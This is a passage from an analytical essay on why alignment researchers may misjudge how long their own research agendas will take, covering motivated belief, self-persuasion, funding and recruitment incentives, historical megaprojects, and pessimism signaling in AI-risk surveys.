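Brunnermeier and colleagues explain these results with a model in which a person does some work now and the rest later. Believing that little work remains makes the present more enjoyable but leads the person to do too little now and too much later. In the model, the person holds the beliefs that maximize average well-being over the two periods.

For example, suppose a project has 12 known units of work, and on average another 12 will appear later. A realistic person would do 12 now and expect to do 12 later. In the simplest version of the model, the best belief for well-being is that only 4 more units will appear. The person then expects 16 units in total and does 8 now, which leaves an average of 16 for later. Some optimism is always worthwhile in this model, because a small step away from realism makes the person clearly more comfortable and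 barely worsens the plan.

The model predicts that people will be more optimistic when they have more to look forward to, and less optimistic when errors have worse consequences for them. Payment for speed gives people more to look forward to, and payment for accuracy makes errors more expensive. In the anagram experiment, the first made participants' predictions more optimistic and the second made them less so. The model was wrong that more realistic predictions would also lead people to finish sooner.

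A researcher asked about a date 20 years away benefits from optimism immediately but would face the consequences of being wrong only much later. The model would therefore predict more optimism about long agendas than about five-minute puzzles. But the model deals with people's beliefs about their own workload, and much of the uncertainty about an agenda is over whether the idea works.

### Debaters who persuade themselves

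Maria's case depends on whether arguing for a claim can make a person believe it. This is hard to test because people usually argue for what they already believe. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, avoided the problem by studying debating competitions, where the organizers assign sides at random. Debaters learn the topic and their side, prepare for 15 minutes without doing research, and then speak. The study covered 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments.

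After preparing but before the debate began, the debaters answered three kinds of question. They estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, each of which would help one side if true. They estimated the chance that the side in favor of the motion would win most of the other debates on the same topic. Excluding their own debate meant that the question measured confidence in the case, not in their own skill. They also divided money between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched one side.

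Debaters tended to believe the facts that helped their side and to expect other teams arguing the same side to win. On each measure, the gap between the sides was about a quarter of a standard deviation. There were only weak signs that their side affected their choice of charity. If estimates of an agenda's duration had a standard deviation of 6 years, as in the self-selection example, a gap of this size would be 1.5 years. In that example, self-selection alone made joiners 7 years too optimistic. But the debaters had spent only 15 minutes on their case and knew their side had been assigned at random, while someone like Maria may have spent years on a case she chose.

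At two of the tournaments, participants were randomly offered a prize of either 5 or 50 euros for accurate answers. The larger prize did not reduce the effect on factual beliefs. Confidence was somewhat lower with the larger prize, but the difference was not statistically significant. After an hour of debate, participants could list more arguments for their opponents' side, but the gap in beliefs was about the same size. More experienced and more successful debaters were less biased about the facts but just as overconfident in their side.

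The effects were only about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the laboratory studies may have used more polarizing topics, or that journals may have favored striking results. They also found a possible reason the bias persists. Judges gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side. If the same is true of grant proposals, a researcher who believes her own pitch has an advantage over one who only pretends to.

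The debaters persuaded themselves partly because they spent more effort on arguments for their own side and then did not allow for this. Maria and David may therefore have made much the same mistake. David reads mostly favorable results, and Maria has spent years thinking up favorable arguments.

### Telling motivated belief from a different starting point

Outside an experiment, motivated belief is hard to prove. Suppose a disappointing result should divide the odds of an agenda succeeding by year 10 by four. An insider who has seen the result says the chance is 50%. She may have started at 50% and dismissed the result because she didn't like it. Or she may have started at 80%, which is odds of four to one, and correctly reduced them to even odds. Someone who hears only her final estimate can't tell which happened.

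Andrew Little's *How to Distinguish Motivated Reasoning from Bayesian Updating* (2025) proves a general version of this, according to *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026) by Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who previously studied the brain mechanisms behind cognitive biases. Little's result applies when an observer doesn't know people's prior beliefs and has only a proxy for their motives, such as their political party. For any motivated reasoner, there is then an unmotivated one with different prior beliefs who would end up with the same observable beliefs.

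Working on an agenda is a proxy of this kind, so a survey that records only people's current estimates can't show how much of an own-agenda gap comes from motivated belief and how much from self-selection.

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring beliefs before the evidence arrives. If the insider had written down her estimate before the experiment, it would have been 50% in one case and 80% in the other. Herd cites a 2024 study by Celniker and Ditto that measured beliefs this way. People judged a scientific study's methods to be worse when its results conflicted with their politics and beliefs than when they did not know the results. Their preferences had an effect separate from that of their prior beliefs. Measuring priors doesn't rule out every innocent explanation, since an insider may discount a bad result because she distrusts, perhaps rightly, the team that produced it.

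Random assignment, which the debating study used, is more convincing because it makes groups alike on average in both their prior beliefs and whom they trust. Herd also cites a 2026 study by Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski, which gave people a personality test and falsely told them that their results matched a particular nation's character. Being placed on "team France" by chance was enough to produce a small but highly significant bias in their judgments.

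Herd cites a 2002 study by Dawson and colleagues, which used a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. About 15% normally looked for evidence that could disprove the rule, but about 50% did so when the rule implied something unpleasant, such as that they might die early. Many people evidently knew how to test a claim properly but did so only when they wanted it to be false. An insider who wants her agenda to succeed may likewise test it less thoroughly than she could.

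Herd concludes that motivation probably accounts for a good part, but not all, of the bias that psychologists attribute to it. He acknowledges that direct evidence is limited because researchers only recently recognized the problem with older studies.

### Whether small biases add up

Most of the effects in these experiments are modest. Herd argues that they could still badly distort beliefs about alignment because they act at several stages of reasoning, and each stage feeds the next. People frame a question, then select, evaluate and remember evidence. They also rely on others whose reasoning went through the same stages.

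Framing can greatly change a probability estimate. Herd contrasts two analyses of the risk of catastrophe from AI. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares listed three conditions that must all hold to avoid a catastrophe, and put the risk above 90%. Researchers could likewise estimate a lower chance of success for an agenda if they list everything that must go right than if they list everything that would have to go wrong for it to fail.

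To estimate the total effect, Herd expresses each bias as a factor that multiplies the odds a person gives to a favored belief. The table shows his figures for a rough caricature of an average scientist, who looks at evidence from all sides but is attached to a preferred framing.

| Stage | Own bias | Bias absorbed from others | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a framing | 1.25 | 1.25 | Both are guesses |
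| Selecting evidence | 1.10 | 1.10 | Both are guesses about a careful reader |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.12 | 1.12 | Own bias estimated from experiments, the other guessed |
| Remembering evidence | 1.10 | 1.10 | Own bias from the high end of experiments, the other guessed |

Multiplying all eight factors gives about 2.9. Because not every bias pushes in the same direction, Herd keeps only 70% of the amount above 1, which is another guess, and gets 2.3. Multiplying the odds by 2.3 would raise a justified confidence of 50% to 69%, and would make an agenda with a 30% chance of succeeding by year 10 seem to have about a 50% chance.

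Herd repeats the calculation for other kinds of thinker. Someone extremely careful ends up at 58% instead of 50%, a typical study participant at 86%, and a highly motivated person in an echo chamber at 97%. The last two figures depend heavily on biased selection of evidence. A meta-analysis of studies of this selection found that the odds of choosing congenial over uncongenial evidence averaged 1.92, and Herd uses 1.9 for the typical participant's own bias. The 97% figure also depends on a guess that people in the echo chamber absorb a fourfold bias from others' selection of evidence.

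Most of the estimated bias comes from guessed factors, even for the average scientist. Keeping only the two factors with experimental support gives a total of about 1.23, which raises a belief that deserves 50% to 55%. Even that figure depends on the assumption that rating an argument 12% more highly moves someone's odds by 12%, which need not be true. Herd calls the numbers very rough and invites readers to substitute their own. No study has measured the combined effect, and the stages' effects may not simply multiply, because someone who notices a mistake at one stage can go back and correct an earlier one.

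Herd better supports the claim that expertise doesn't protect against this kind of bias. He reports that knowledge and intelligence don't usually reduce it, since people can use them both to defend a conclusion and to correct it. Good expert intuition also needs practice with rapid, clear feedback, and alignment researchers get little feedback on their broad forecasts. Herd doesn't assume that the bias always favors optimism, because some people are attached to seeing themselves as willing to face bad news.

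### Overrating a theory without any motive

Researchers may overrate their own work even if they have no wish for it to succeed. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations of scientific communities to test how well scientists could judge their own theories. The simulated scientists explored an invented world with patches of regular structure surrounded by random noise. Each ran experiments, fitted a small neural network to the results as its theory, and shared data with others. Scientists whose theories did poorly often copied parts of theories that appeared to do better.

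The simulated scientists had no careers to protect and no way to lie. They could judge a theory only by how well it fit the data they had, while Louis and Dubova could also check it against the true structure of the simulated world. Louis and Dubova found that theories generally looked better to the scientists than they really were, even in simulations where the scientists learned nothing from one another.

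One cause was overfitting, in which a theory fits chance features of the data it was built on and then does badly on new data. Scientists with more flexible theories had a larger gap between apparent and actual success. They also tended to run new experiments where their theory had already done well. David similarly reads papers that agree with him, but the scientists did not share his preference for good news.

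The size of the gap is hard to interpret, because Louis and Dubova describe apparent and actual success using different measures of error. The trend is more informative. As the world became more complex, the theories' actual performance got worse but their apparent performance stayed about the same, so the scientists couldn't tell that they were doing worse.

Copying apparently successful theories widened the gap between apparent and actual success. Louis and Dubova also searched for the habits that would make theories look most successful. Compared with randomly chosen habits, those they found ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success but only the 32nd for actual success.

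The simulated scientists did not forecast dates, but a researcher who thinks a theory explains more than it does will probably also think less work remains. If researchers overfit their own results and judge other agendas more realistically, an own-agenda gap will appear even without self-selection, wishful thinking or misreporting. Anonymity and payment wouldn't remove it, because the researchers would already be giving their honest best estimate. To correct the bias, they would need to test the theory on data they hadn't used to build it.

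## What fundraising and recruitment reward

An alignment organization looking for money tends to make three claims: advanced AI is near, alignment is a hard problem, and the organization's own agenda will succeed soon. These claims are easy to confuse because they often appear in the same pitch, but a person can consistently accept any of them and reject the others. For example, a researcher might expect advanced AI within five years, think alignment is very hard, and give their own agenda a 5% chance of ever working.

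The first two claims make the cause look urgent, so an organization can gain by exaggerating both. Exaggerating the third can backfire, because donors have little reason to fund an agenda that seems either hopeless or certain to succeed without their money.

If AI will arrive in five years, an agenda that needs twenty will finish too late. An organization that tells donors AI is coming soon therefore has a reason to give an early date for its own agenda too, or to argue that unfinished work would still be useful.

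### How much a grant seems to buy

A simple model shows which estimates would attract a funder who wants to make the most difference. Suppose that an agenda's chance of success, p, rises with effort along a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steepest in the middle:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x measures effort. The slope of the curve is p(1 − p), and the value of a small grant is proportional to that slope. Equivalently, a grant of a given size multiplies the odds of success by the same factor whatever the agenda's initial probability of success. The table uses a grant that raises the odds by 10%.

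| Stated chance of success | p(1 − p) | Percentage points the grant adds | Apparent value if the applicant says 50% instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.9 | 2.8 times as high |
| 30% | 0.21 | 2.0 | 1.2 times as high |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.4 | unchanged |
| 70% | 0.21 | 2.0 | 1.2 times as high |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.8 | 2.8 times as high |

An applicant who privately gives their agenda a 10% chance of success gains by overstating that chance, and one who gives it 90% gains just as much by understating it. The incentive is weak near 50%, since raising an estimate from 40% to 50% makes the grant look only 4% more valuable. If everyone followed these incentives, the estimates would cluster around 50% and hide the differences between agendas, which the funder most needs to know.

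Some funders simply back the agenda most likely to succeed, which gives every applicant a reason to claim a higher chance. Applicants can also exaggerate the effect of the grant, for example by saying that the agenda has a 10% chance without it and a 50% chance with it. Nobody can check both estimates afterward, because the agenda will either get the grant or not.

### When funders reward speed or alarm

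A funder with a deadline counts only success by that date. Of the two invented agendas in the first section, one has a 30% chance of success by year 10 and 45% by year 20, and its slower rival has 10% and 65%. If p is the chance of success by the deadline, then with a year-20 deadline p(1 − p) is 0.25 for the first agenda and 0.23 for the rival. A year-10 deadline lowers these values to 0.21 and 0.09.

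The rival's leaders can claim a 35% chance of success by year 10 and win back everything they lost, without changing their estimate for year 20. Rewarding speed therefore gives the leaders of slow agendas the strongest reason to predict earlier dates, and they can do so while their overall odds still look modest.

Donors who respond to alarm create a different incentive. Suppose a donor values a grant at p(1 − p) times the chance of disaster if the agenda fails, where p is the chance that the agenda works. If p is 50% and the chance of disaster is 20%, the value is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. The applicant persuades the donor that alignment is much harder than it looked, which raises the chance of disaster to 60% but lowers p to 20%. The value is now 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.096, so the grant looks almost twice as valuable.

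Alarm stops attracting donations once it makes the agenda look hopeless. If the same argument had lowered the agenda's chance of success to 5%, the result would have been 0.0285, little more than half the original value. The pitch that raises the most money from this donor presents a grave problem and an agenda with a fair chance of solving it. An organization that has exaggerated the difficulty of alignment may then need to exaggerate its own prospects so that they still look fair.

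### Taylor's argument about AI timelines

In 2019 the researcher Jessica Taylor argued that money and status push forecasts of artificial general intelligence toward early dates. Her argument concerns the first of the three claims, that advanced AI is near. She starts from the premise that optimistic entrepreneurs raise more money than cautious ones, because the leader of an expensive project has to maintain that it is worth the cost. AI projects matter more if AI is possible soon, so their leaders have a reason to overstate how likely that is.

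Taylor's next premise is that if a dangerous competitor is about to build AI, then "we" deserve the resources to build it first and more safely. Exaggerating the competitor's progress therefore strengthens the case for funding. She compared this to the Cold War "missile gap", a false claim of Soviet superiority that helped justify building more American weapons.

She also argued that the field corrects such errors badly. AI researchers shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he attacked their methods in 1965. More recently, critics of the psychologist Gary Marcus complained that he criticized deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, without offering a solution. If skeptics must propose another route to AI before anyone will listen, every acceptable contribution is a reason to think AI might come soon. Secrecy makes this worse. Taylor described an organization that expected AI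 within 20 years but would not reveal many of its reasons, on the grounds that they might help someone build it sooner.

Taylor concluded that forecasts were systematically too early, though she did not claim that AI within 20 years was impossible. She attributed most of the distortion to unconscious bias, but she also wrote of lies and scams, and readers objected that this blurred the line between unconscious bias and deliberate deception.

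The most damaging objection was that incentives also push researchers toward late estimates. Several prominent AI researchers were publicly saying that human-level AI was far off. Researchers who remembered earlier collapses in AI funding had reason to fear another wave of hype, and regarded late dates as the respectable view. One commenter pointed out that a researcher could say general AI was distant but narrow applications would be profound, and so look important without having to think about the dangers. Taylor accepted that such pressures existed and said they could be modeled along with the rest. But her argument depends on the pressure toward early dates being stronger, and she didn't measure either.

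Other commenters objected that a motive to make a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. If executives predict early dates because their companies profit from such predictions, the predictions are poor evidence, but the profit motive isn't evidence for late dates. The same objection applies to criticism of people on the opposite side, including academics and think tanks, who can make their advice more valuable by calling a technology dangerous.

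Marcus's case turned out to be weak support. Commenters argued that his critics had objected to him claiming credit for a point others had made, and had not been defending early dates. One of the critics Taylor quoted replied that he was more skeptical about general AI than Marcus was.

A commenter suggested a compromise on secrecy that would work equally well for forecasts about research agendas. Forecasters could publish their full probability distribution and state how much of it rests on arguments they won't share. Readers could then compare the forecast with others and discount the part based on undisclosed arguments, although they still couldn't check those arguments.

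Events since 2019 have supported the people Taylor distrusted. One commenter returned six years later to say that AI's boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right that people were underrating it. Taylor could still be right that funding rewards predicting early dates, but that alone doesn't justify shifting a forecast by several years.

Taylor's argument does not transfer directly to alignment agendas. "AI is near" and "our project will succeed soon" are almost the same claim for a company that builds AI, but they are separate claims for an alignment organization. AI arriving early can even make an alignment agenda less likely to succeed, because it leaves less time for the work. Taylor's two main historical cases differ in the same way, since the Human Brain Project involved a team's promise about its own work and the Fifth Generation case mostly involved fear of other people's work.

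### The Human Brain Project

Taylor cited a 2009 promise by the neuroscientist Henry Markram to simulate a human brain within ten years. In *A brain in a supercomputer*, a TED talk, Markram (2009) did say "We can do it within 10 years". He added that "if we do succeed" he would send a hologram to speak there. The second remark allows for failure, so his estimate, like those in the first section, gives a date for success if it comes but no probability that it will.

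Some of Taylor's other details were wrong. She wrote that the project received €1.3 billion from the European Union and was widely considered a failure by 2013. Markram gave his talk as director of an earlier project, Blue Brain. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the Human Brain Project began only in 2013, with a promise of €1 billion, and received €607 million over ten years, including €406 million from the EU.

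The promised date seems to have moved. In 2009, the target was ten years away. About four years later, in the project's first year, Markram was still saying that it could simulate the brain at the level of cells within a decade, according to Scientific American.

The promise may have helped to raise the money. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist outside the project, told Scientific American that it might not have won funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". That is an informed opinion about a single decision, and nobody can rerun the competition with a more modest proposal to test it. But it fits Taylor's premise and suggests that the European Commission did not discount bold claims by much.

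Many neuroscientists thought the goal absurd from the start, according to *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (2019), because researchers still struggled to model the 302 neurons of a roundworm, let alone the 86 billion in a human brain. In 2014, after the leadership cut much of the cognitive research and 18 laboratories left, more than 150 scientists signed a protest letter, which eventually drew nearly 800 signatures. A committee largely agreed with the signatories, and in 2015 the project's board dissolved the three-person executive committee that included Markram. He blamed political resistance for slowing the work.

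So the date that may have won over a funder also alienated people the project needed. A leader who plans to ask the same specialists for help, or the same funder for a second grant, has more reason to be careful than one who needs to persuade an audience only once.

The project never simulated a whole human brain, as Markram had promised, but it did produce useful results. Its scientists mapped about 200 brain regions, built a shared research platform, and developed personalized brain models that a clinical trial is testing in epilepsy surgery. A funder who wanted to score Markram's estimate would have to decide in advance whether such results counted as success.

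### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project ran from 1982 to 1992 and aimed to build computers for artificial intelligence, using many processors in parallel and programs based on formal logic. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

Taylor used the case to argue that exaggerating a rival's progress brings in money. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reproduces much of the New York Times story she relied on, which describes fear in the United States that Japan would leapfrog the American computer industry. American companies formed a research consortium in response, and the Defense Department began a large program on intelligent systems, partly to meet the Japanese challenge.

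The evidence that anyone lied is thin. In a passage Taylor quoted, the Times reported that some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had "perhaps" overstated the threat to win government support. These anonymous, hedged remarks about other people's motives support a suspicion that some researchers exaggerated, but can't show how many did or whether those researchers believed what they said.

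Whatever their motives, the Americans could appeal for support by saying that Japan's research might succeed, without promising that their own would succeed by any date. An alignment organization can similarly warn that a careless company is close to building advanced AI, and readers would learn very little from the warning about how long the organization thinks its own agenda will take.

Accounts differ on whether Japan's researchers overestimated their own progress. The Times judged that the project had missed many of its ambitious goals and produced little that Japan's computer industry wanted. The Los Angeles Times (1989) quoted an observer who complained that a machine had 64 parallel processors instead of the originally planned 1,000. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that critics had first called him reckless for setting grand goals and then blamed him for failing to reach them.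 He also said that outsiders had exaggerated the project's aims.

Computer scientists who evaluated Japan's Fifth Generation project in 1992 judged it more favorably. Shapiro (1992) concluded that it had reached its technological goals, and that its applications showed the approach to be practical but not clearly superior to others. He had hoped that ten years would be enough to settle whether it was superior and to put commercial products well on their way. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, called the project a major success but conceded that some estimates for speech processing had been too ambitious. These verdicts should also be discounted somewhat, because Shapiro said he had believed in the logic-programming approach.

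Much of the disagreement is over the project's purpose. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that its main purpose was basic research for the international community, and that it was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. By that standard, the lack of commercial products isn't a missed deadline. The Times explained the disappointment without appealing to fundraising. It said that a path that seemed wise in 1982 no longer matched the direction of the computer industry by 1992.

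Both of Taylor's cases are also famous because they disappointed people, so they can't show how often ambitious promises fail or whether projects that promised less would have finished closer to schedule.

### What experts and applicants do when money is at stake

The UK launched its Technology Foresight Programme in 1994 to tie public spending on science and technology more closely to wealth creation and quality of life, according to POST, Parliament's office for science and technology. The experts such a programme consults may work on the technologies they are asked about, so those who predict that a technology will arrive soon could be steering money toward their own field.

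In *The UK technology foresight programme*, Brandes (2009) later assessed the experts' estimates. But dates alone can't show whether anyone gamed the exercise, because an expert who sincerely overrated a technology would have given the same early date as one seeking a grant.

Interviews can get closer to motives, because some people admit to exaggerating. *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (2017) draws on interviews with 50 academics in the UK and Australia, where research councils required applicants to describe how their work might benefit people outside universities. *Impact sensationalism* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016), a summary of what these academics said, reports that some described the statements as illusions or made-up stories that they needed in order to compete. One UK professor said of such a claim, "Would I believe it? No, would it help me get the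 money – yes."

This is strategic reporting, like Anna's in the previous section, who wrote 8 years in her proposal but privately believed 20. The pressure came from employers as well as funders. An Australian professor said that an academic who refused to go along with this would be in trouble with their head of department. The conflict was sharpest in theoretical fields, where practical benefits are hardest to foresee. The benefits of much alignment research are also hard to foresee.

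The UK councils did not require applicants to exaggerate. They said that the quality of the research came first, and that applicants who saw no route to practical benefits could use the statement to explain why. Academics who had assessed grants disagreed about whether the statements affected decisions. Applicants apparently exaggerated because they thought it would help, so a funder that privately ignores optimistic dates will keep receiving them until applicants learn that the dates don't affect its decisions.

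Some people disputed that this was dishonest. An Australian lecturer described it as using imagination to show how the work might fit into a bigger picture. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, said that only a few proposals went too far and that expert reviewers could tell plausible claims from fictitious ones. Reviewers can probably catch the wildest claims, but they would find it harder to catch an applicant who shortens a 20-year estimate to 12, because 12 years may be plausible.

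The interviews show that some applicants knowingly exaggerate, but fifty people's recollections can't show how common this is or whether it wins grants. They also concern the size of future benefits, not when they will arrive. An applicant willing to inflate benefits is probably also willing to promise them too early, though a date is riskier because it can eventually be proved wrong.

### What candidates hear

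Recruits contribute years of work rather than money, and this changes which estimate is most likely to persuade them. Candidates who want to make the most difference may reason like the funder in the model and prefer an agenda whose success is in doubt. Those who also need publications, a doctorate or a reputation benefit if the agenda succeeds early in their careers, so they have a reason to prefer a 90% chance of success to a 50% one.

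A leader could therefore tell funders that success is uncertain and tell candidates that it is likely. Sounding too confident can hurt recruitment too, because people who think a problem is nearly solved may go elsewhere. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, mentioned in the first section, quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. An ambitious candidate is most likely to be attracted by hearing that the approach will work and that the important discoveries are still to come.

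Candidates are also less able than funders to check what they hear. A funder can compare written proposals and pay reviewers. A student may hear about an agenda in a talk or from a possible supervisor, and may not know anyone who considered it and turned it down. The neuroscientists who rejected Markram's goal already knew how hard it was to model a few hundred neurons, but newcomers to a field don't yet have that kind of knowledge.

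Recruits would tend to share the leader's optimism even if the pitch barely changed anyone's beliefs, because people who remained unconvinced wouldn't join. Suppose that candidates' own estimates for an agenda are normally distributed, with a mean of 20 years and a standard deviation of 6, and that only those who expect success within 15 years join. About 20% of candidates would join, and their average estimate would be 11.6 years.

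Now suppose the leader gives a talk that lowers every candidate's estimate by three years. The share who join rises to 37%, but the recruits' average estimate falls only to 10.9 years. The talk makes the original recruits three years more optimistic, but it also brings in people whose estimates were too high for them to join before and are now just below 15. An exaggerated pitch can therefore nearly double recruitment while barely changing the recruits' average estimate, so a funder who hears "about 11 years" from them can't tell whether the leader exaggerated.

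After joining, recruits have further reasons to stay optimistic. They have given up other options, and they learn about the agenda mostly from people who chose it. They may also soon give the recruiting talk themselves, which may strengthen their belief, since the debaters in the previous section came to favor an assigned side after 15 minutes of preparation. A leader who knowingly gave too early a date could end up with a team that sincerely believes it.

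A funder who asks the recruits for a second opinion may therefore hear the leader's figure again, even if they answer anonymously. The funder would learn more by asking what they expected before hearing the pitch, if they remember, and what evidence has changed their minds since.

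## Pessimism as a signal

Some insiders tell funders that their agenda will take decades or will probably fail. They may believe this, or they may be engaging in pessimism signaling, which means stating a gloomier estimate than the one they hold. For example, a researcher who privately gives her agenda a 40% chance of success might tell colleagues 15% because 40% would sound naive.

### Other reasons for a gloomy answer

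A survey records what people say, so pessimism signaling is easy to confuse with four other things.

The simplest explanation for a pessimistic estimate is that the researcher believes it. Researchers struggle with the hardest parts of a problem every day, which can make success feel remote even when it is close. Two years before he helped achieve powered flight, Wilbur Wright reportedly thought it was fifty years away. He was badly wrong, but if he believed it, he wasn't signaling.

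People also make cautious promises to avoid blame. Suppose a researcher thinks her agenda has a 50% chance of succeeding by year 10 and a 90% chance by year 25. If a funder asks when she can promise results, "25 years" is an honest answer. That answer is a signal only if she gives it when asked for the date by which success is as likely as not.

Others are pessimistic only about rival agendas. A researcher who calls most alignment work useless may be quite hopeful about her own.

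People who think alignment is hard are more likely to work on it, so a survey of the field will show more pessimism than a survey of everyone who has considered the problem, even if every respondent answers honestly.

| Reason for the gloomy answer | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Pessimism signaling | The same person is more hopeful in private or before another audience |
| Sincere pessimism | The answer is the same in private |
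| Cautious promising | The person gives an earlier date when asked for even odds |
| Pessimism about rivals | The person rates their own agenda much higher |
| Entry to the field | People who considered the field but didn't join are more hopeful |

### Gloom about the field, hope for the agenda

People are more likely to enter alignment research if they believe the problem is hard, and those who later decide it is nearly solved have less reason to stay. They are also more likely to join a particular agenda if they believe its approach works. These two selection effects should make researchers pessimistic about alignment as a whole but optimistic about their own part of it.

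Suppose people who have thought about alignment give the average agenda a 40% chance of success. The more pessimistic ones join the field because they think the problem needs more help, and they give the average agenda 30%. Each then compares five agendas and joins the one that seems most promising, which they tend to overrate for the reasons given earlier. If they give their own agenda 42%, the other four must average 27%.

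These researchers are 15 percentage points more hopeful about their own agenda than about the others. But a funder who compared their 42% estimate for their own agenda with outsiders' 40% estimate for the average agenda would conclude that they were hardly biased. If the outsiders are right, the two filters nearly cancel out. If the more pessimistic people who joined the field are right about the average, and no agenda is better than the rest, 42% is 12 points too high. A researcher known for pessimism may therefore still be too optimistic about their own agenda.

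Someone who attended an AI safety retreat joked that the researchers there thought either most or all AI safety research was useless. The two filters predict the first group, if those researchers made an exception for their own work, but not the second, because the filters give nobody a reason to join an agenda they consider useless.

### What surveys of the field have found

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally don't believe current research is on track to solve alignment. They also doubt that existing agendas cover the range of plausible approaches well. This fits the first filter, but it doesn't show whether respondents exempted their own agendas.

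An older survey comes closer to testing both halves of the prediction. In August 2020, 75 AI safety and governance researchers estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The mean estimate was 23% and the median was 10%. When they estimated the chance if people aligned with effective altruism, longtermism or the rationalist community did no further work on the problem, the mean rose to 32% and the median to 25%.

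The respondents thought the danger was serious and that their own community's efforts would reduce it substantially. This matches the predicted pattern, though for a whole community instead of a single agenda. Nobody asked a comparison group how much the same work would help, so the respondents may have been right.

Answers also vary widely between organizations. In May 2021, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. In one question, respondents estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The mean answer was 40%. The five respondents who named MIRI as their employer averaged 80%, while those who named OpenAI averaged about 20%.

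Signaling could produce this difference if MIRI's staff wanted to show loyalty to a pessimistic organization, or if OpenAI's staff wanted to show loyalty to a company that builds AI. But each organization may also have hired people who already shared its outlook, or persuaded others after they joined. With about five people in each group, a few unusual respondents could also have changed the averages substantially.

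In a second question, respondents estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse because humanity did too little technical safety research. MIRI's respondents averaged 70%. The survey's stated comparison was a huge effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working for two hundred years before advanced AI arrived. MIRI's high average therefore implies pessimism about how much research humanity would actually do, but confidence that enough research would make a large difference.

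The 2021 survey found more pessimism than the 2020 one, even though the 2020 question also covered deliberate misuse of AI. MIRI staff made up 19% of the respondents who gave an affiliation in 2021, compared with 2% in 2020. But removing the five known MIRI respondents lowers the 2021 mean only from 40% to 35%. The 2020 format may also have made low answers seem more normal, because respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%.

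### Why gloom might earn respect

The first evidence that signaling occurs comes from the observations of people in the field, which don't show how often it happens. One writer on alignment complained that people sometimes adopt the positions of prominent figures or organizations to gain status or resources, or to fit in. If those figures are pessimists, an ambitious newcomer has a reason to sound pessimistic. The organizer of the 2021 survey warned that some respondents might have wanted to please him, since they knew he put a high probability on AI risk.

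Experiments on criticism suggest why pessimism could be attractive. For a 1983 paper, Teresa Amabile showed 55 students excerpts from two New York Times book reviews by the same reviewer. She removed the reviewer's name and rewrote each excerpt in a positive and a negative version, according to Hot Air's *A sad fact of life* (2014). The students thought the negative reviewer was more intelligent. They did so even when independent judges considered the positive review better and more forceful, according to the abstract, quoted in Bakadesuyo's *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*. The students also found negative reviewers less likeable.

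People seem to know that criticism can make them look clever. Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people gave harsher ratings when they expected a higher-status audience. In another study, reported by the news site Inverse, people trying to appear smart rated a film and an essay lower than people trying to be liked did. A junior researcher speaking to senior colleagues may feel a similar pressure to be critical.

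However, in a series of studies reported in *Are Critics More Credible?*, Kim and Goodman (2023) found that readers usually judged negative reviewers of products and services to be less credible, apparently because they expected reviews to be positive. The effect disappeared when readers had no such expectation.

| Subject of the review | Credibility of negative reviewer | Credibility of positive reviewer |
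|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner, ordinary expectations | 3.60 | 4.41 |
| Vacuum cleaner, low expectations | 4.22 | 4.07 |
| Batteries and chocolates, where readers expect praise | 3.94 | 4.61 |
| Public parking and the vehicle licensing office, where readers expect complaints | 4.21 | 4.24 |

The differences in the second and fourth rows are not statistically significant. So when readers expected complaints, they did not penalize critics, but they did not favor them over people who gave praise either. If alignment researchers are like these readers, a pessimistic community would not penalize or reward members for being pessimistic.

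All these experiments involve judgments of other people's work, or of products and services, so they are most relevant to what a researcher says about the field or about rival agendas. An author who criticizes her own book may look modest or incompetent instead of brilliant, but the studies didn't test this.

Audiences outside the field may also have different expectations. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that research on catastrophic AI risk often meets with skepticism, even from experts. A researcher who wants skeptics to take her seriously has a reason to sound less worried about AI. She might still predict a late date for her own agenda's success, since promising early success could also seem unserious.

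### How reputation changes a forecast

A researcher could shade an estimate toward pessimism even if nobody admired pessimism. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models a forecaster who wants to seem well informed. She and her audience share some public information, and she also has private evidence. Her honest forecast is an average of the two, weighted by their reliability.

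Suppose the public information suggests that an agenda will take 30 years, while a researcher's equally reliable private evidence suggests 10. Her honest forecast is 20. If she reports 20, an audience that trusts her can infer that her evidence pointed to 10. But she expects the agenda to take about 20 years, so she expects evidence that pointed to 10 to look inaccurate in the end. She would seem better informed if the audience thought her evidence had pointed to 20, so she says 25, halfway between 20 and the public estimate of 30.

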